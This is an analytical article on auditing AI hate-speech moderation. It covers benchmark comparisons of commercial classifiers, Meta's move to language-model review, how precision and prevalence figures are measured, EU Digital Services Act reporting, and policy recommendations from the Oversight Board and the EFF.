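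Some of the largest differences between systems were on positive sentences. Most systems gave average scores below 0.02 to praise of groups named in neutral terms, but for positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's moderation service gave more than 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.03. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with a racial slur for Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither set of scores is clearly right, because under Meta's policy the verdict might depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group, and a constructed sentence has no speaker.

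Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, so its averages for the affected groups include only the sentences it scored.

### What constructed sentences can show

Building sentences from parts lets researchers isolate the effect of naming a particular group, because if two sentences differ only in the group they name, the group must be the reason for any difference in score. Real posts about Christians and about Muslims also differ in length, topic and hostility, and researchers can never fully separate those effects from the effect of the group.

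The drawback is that people don't write like this. The 1.3 million sentences are built from a short list of phrases, so the dataset's size is a poor measure of how much of the language it covers. It contains no irony, coded terms, quotations or replies, which cause many of the errors in the labelling experiments. It also can't be used to estimate how often two services would disagree about an ordinary day's posts. Fasching and Lelkes had no human labels for the sentences, so they could measure disagreement but not accuracy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they are now comparing the scores with people's judgements. Fasching also considers it "highly likely" that large platforms use or are seriously considering these systems or similar ones. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't establish it, and the chat models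 it tested are now several generations old.

### Five commercial services on labelled text

Auditors can measure a service's errors by testing it on labelled datasets. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets: comments from news sites (Civil Comments), short posts (HateXplain), posts that rely on stereotypes (SBIC), and mostly machine-written statements (ToxiGen). The table shows the share of harmless texts each service wrongly flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts it missed.

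| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |

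(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the paper prints a miss rate of 33%. Half the texts were hateful, so the accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% in the same row imply 54%, which is the figure used here.)

No service did well on every dataset. Amazon's service made few errors on news comments but wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless texts in HateXplain. Most services wrongly flagged many texts in HateXplain, where the hate is explicit, and missed many hateful texts in the two datasets where the hate is implied.

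Part of the problem is the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but it had an 83% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Providers largely leave customers to set their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask them for better guidance on how to do it.

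The services also react to the names of groups. ToxiGen has 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority. On average, "gay" raised a sentence's score by 0.24, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives. Of those from OpenAI's service, 15% were neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged for the group name alone, and another 16% were counter-speech or reclaimed language. But the two researchers considered 10% hateful after all and were unsure about another 13%, so OpenAI's service may have been right to flag nearly a quarter of them.

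At least one of these services, Amazon's, uses BERT, an older kind of language model that can't hold a conversation and was never trained to refuse anything. Its scores still rose when harmless sentences mentioned Muslims and Jews, so refusal training can't be the only source of this fault.

Both audits mostly cover English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by contrast, tests Perspective and GPT-5.1 alongside open classifiers for several languages and countries. The researchers found no open classifier to test for Kenya.

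### Meta's move to language models

The largest known deployment is Meta's. Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the systems as built on large language models. Meta promised to switch only where the new systems consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still decide the most serious cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

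Meta announced several early results. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also covered languages spoken by 98% of people online; Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Most of the examples involved fraud, impersonation or stolen accounts, and none involved hateful conduct, satire or reclaimed slurs, so the announcement provides no evidence about the posts that language models have the most trouble classifying. The language coverage figure also doesn't measure how well the systems judge posts in each language.

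Meta's shift to AI moderation then went faster than "the next few years" suggests. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by late June. Drawing on a Financial Times report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) adds that the share would reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Unnamed insiders told the newspaper that the aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and cited quality. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder) reports that in Meta's tests since March, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

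*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some employees gave a different account, telling the Guardian in November that the change had been "really a mess". They said the systems misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users had more trouble reaching anyone who could correct a mistake. Meta replied by repeating the 13% and 10% figures and added that everyone on its platforms was subject to the same rules and that people could appeal.

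These accounts include no counts and come from a few anonymous people who see the failures that reach them. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a system may also judge it harshly. Still, the accounts match the earlier complaints to the Financial Times and describe the same kinds of error that independent experiments have found in comparable models.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

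Meta's figures and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. A model that makes 13% fewer wrongful removals and finds 10% more violations would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. Its precision would be 91.9% (990/1,077), compared with 90% for the reviewers. This is a real improvement, but users whose posts are removed would hardly notice it.

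The calculation also assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, which Meta hasn't specified. It also hasn't published how many violations the reviewers were finding. If they were finding 500 of every 1,000 violations, the model would find 550 and miss 450.

An average can also hide a decline. Imagine that languages such as English and Spanish account for 80% of the reviewers' mistakes and all other languages for 20%. If the model makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 15% more in the second, the overall change is

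$$0.8 \times (-20\%) + 0.2 \times (+15\%) = -13\%$$

Meta could then report the same figure even if moderation had worsened for speakers of dozens of languages. Results for each language would show whether this has happened, but Meta has published none.

It is also unclear who decided what counted as a mistake. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta describes comparing the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible way to test whether a model follows Meta's policy, but according to heise online, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the same kind of reviewer supplied both the training examples and the correct answers, the models had an advantage like the one guard classifiers have on their developers' own test sets. The comparison also needs a rule for posts on which experienced reviewers disagree,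 and Meta hasn't described one.

The type of model Meta uses is also uncertain. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Both are general models whose public versions decline harmful requests. But Meta hasn't disclosed whether the moderation versions keep their refusal training, whether they are given the policy text, or how often they decline to give a verdict. If "trained on past decisions" means fine-tuning, the system is closer to a guard classifier than to a prompted chat model, and its performance would be weak evidence of whether refusal training prepares a model for moderation.

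### Precision and prevalence

Meta publishes better evidence about wrongful removals than most companies. It regularly samples content it has removed or otherwise acted on and has people relabel it. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta uses these labels to estimate precision for a majority of its enforcement actions. Because the sample doesn't depend on user complaints, it includes mistakes that users never appealed.

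Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of wrongful removals on Instagram therefore fell from at most 13% to about 8% as Meta was introducing language models. But Meta had also been narrowing its automated enforcement since early 2025, which by itself should raise precision. The figures also combine decisions by people, older classifiers and language models, so the improvement can't be credited to the language models without separate figures for each.

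Meta says it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025. Even at that low rate, if users posted 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed up to 200 million in three months. The rate also varies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

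Precision does not account for missed violations, which Meta covers separately by estimating how common prohibited content is on its apps. On Facebook, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. If the models that help measure prevalence resemble those that help remove nudity, both may miss the same images, and the estimate would fall without any change in what users see. Changes in human labelling can also shift the estimate, and Meta attributed earlier rises in measured nudity largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples.

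### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly fills these gaps. It requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. According to Meta's update on the Oversight Board's recommendations, the company's DSA reports also cover government requests and reports from users and "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports take priority.

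Meta's 13% figure is not broken down by language. The Act requires such a breakdown, but only for official EU languages. These don't include Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, so the requirement leaves out many of the users with the most reason to worry. The Act also doesn't prescribe a formula for accuracy, so one company could relabel a random sample of removals while another counted successful appeals, and their percentages would not be comparable.

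Platforms must also send a statement of reasons for each removal to the public DSA Transparency Database. The statement includes the ground for the decision, whether software detected the content, and whether software made the decision. This lets researchers compare how much platforms automate and which rules they invoke. The database doesn't include the posts, so nobody outside the company can relabel them to check whether the decisions were right. It also has no record of posts that a platform wrongly left up, and its "automated" label doesn't distinguish a chat model from a list of banned words.

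### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals seem to offer a ready-made measure of error, since a reversal is the platform's own admission that something went wrong. However, the reversal rate depends on who appeals and who hears the appeal. Let $e$ be the share of removals that are wrong. Let $a_w$ and $a_r$ be the shares of wrongly and rightly removed posts whose authors appeal, and $u_w$ and $u_r$ the shares of those appeals that succeed. The share of appeals that end in a reversal is

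$$R = \frac{e\,a_w u_w + (1-e)\,a_r u_r}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of those removals are wrong, so $e$ is 10%. Of the wronged users, 30% appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, which gives 300 appeals and 240 reversals. Of the 9,000 users whose posts did break the rules, 5% appeal and 4% of those appeals succeed, which adds 450 appeals and 18 reversals. In total, 258 of 750 appeals succeed.

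The platform's true error rate is 10%. A critic would be misusing the data by reporting that the platform got 34% of its decisions wrong, and so would the platform by replying that it reversed only 2.6% of its removals.

The platform can also improve its figures without making fewer mistakes. If it hid the appeal button and half as many users appealed, whether or not their posts were wrongly removed, reversals would drop to 1.3% of removals. If it let the model that removed the posts decide the appeals, the model would probably repeat most of its errors, as overconfident models tend to do when asked twice. If only 10% of the wronged users who appealed then succeeded, the reversal rate would fall from 34% to about 6%, and more people would lose posts they should have kept.

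Real restorations are even harder to interpret. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* page on hateful conduct explains that the company also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself or when circumstances change, and that, for safety reasons, some removals cannot be appealed. A removal can also be wrong even if the appeal fails. Meta admitted that it had wrongly removed the five posts with reclaimed or innocent slurs only after the Oversight Board took up the cases.

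Reversals are still useful as a warning. If successful appeals suddenly double for posts in one language, something has probably changed, and reviewers can look at those posts. To find the error rate, a platform has to sample removals whether or not they were appealed, as Meta does for its precision figure.

An ambiguously worded figure can cause just as much confusion. York and McSherry cite documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, according to which Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left few of them up. The figure is a reason to demand results for Arabic, but not an estimate of them, because the software is older than today's language models.

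### The case for automation

None of this shows that human reviewers would do better. Reading 200 billion items in a quarter, at ten seconds each, would take about 1.1 million full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to choose what people see, and the practical question is how much it should decide alone. Software is also faster, which matters because a scam or a threat does most of its damage before a reviewer could reach it.

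Reviewing content also harms the people who do it. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems. York and McSherry are wary of automation but consider relief for these workers its main benefit. In an EFF post, they add that the people who train the models are exposed to similar material.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, lists further possible gains from language models: fewer posts removed by mistake, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. The explanations would need checking, because a model can cite a rule that did not affect its verdict.

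CyberWell, a group that tracks antisemitism online and wants more hate removed, also defends automation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a comment to the Board, it says it expects language models to handle larger volumes and free reviewers for harder cases. The comment also documents posts that would be hard for the models to classify. In one Instagram video, an AI-generated Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz beside the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because the words sound alike. A system that judged only the caption could easily let the video through.

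### What the Board and the EFF ask of platforms

The Oversight Board has not yet settled its recommendations. In October it announced a research project and invited comments on how to route posts to people, handle appeals and audit the models. It also repeated its March call for safeguards against bias and invented facts, independent oversight during the change, and enough data to judge performance. The Board is one of the few outsiders to have had early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential. Unless its report includes error rates, readers will have to rely on the Board's impression of the system instead of Meta's.

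The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes firmer demands in its July 2026 recommendations. York and McSherry argue that automated systems should help human moderators, not replace them, and that people should decide appeals. They want companies to disclose when and how they use automation, and to audit their systems and suppliers for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. They also ask lawmakers not to pass laws that force platforms to automate, as a legal duty to remove posts quickly can do.

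The demand that people decide appeals is the easiest to justify, because it gives users a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the model's blind spots. A blanket rule against replacing moderators is harder to defend. If a model proved better than reviewers at spotting stolen accounts, requiring human review would leave more users defrauded. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards that the EFF endorses, offer a more workable test, allowing automated removal only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. This would let a platform automate one rule or language at a time, if it had evidence for each.

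That evidence takes effort to gather, particularly for missed violations. If one post in 500 breaks a rule, an auditor would have to label 100,000 random posts to find 200 violations, and would need a fresh sample for every language. An auditor with access to the classifier's scores could label far fewer posts by sampling more heavily from the score range where violations are likely, then weighting the results to correct for this. But only the platform can supply the scores and the posts, including those it removed.
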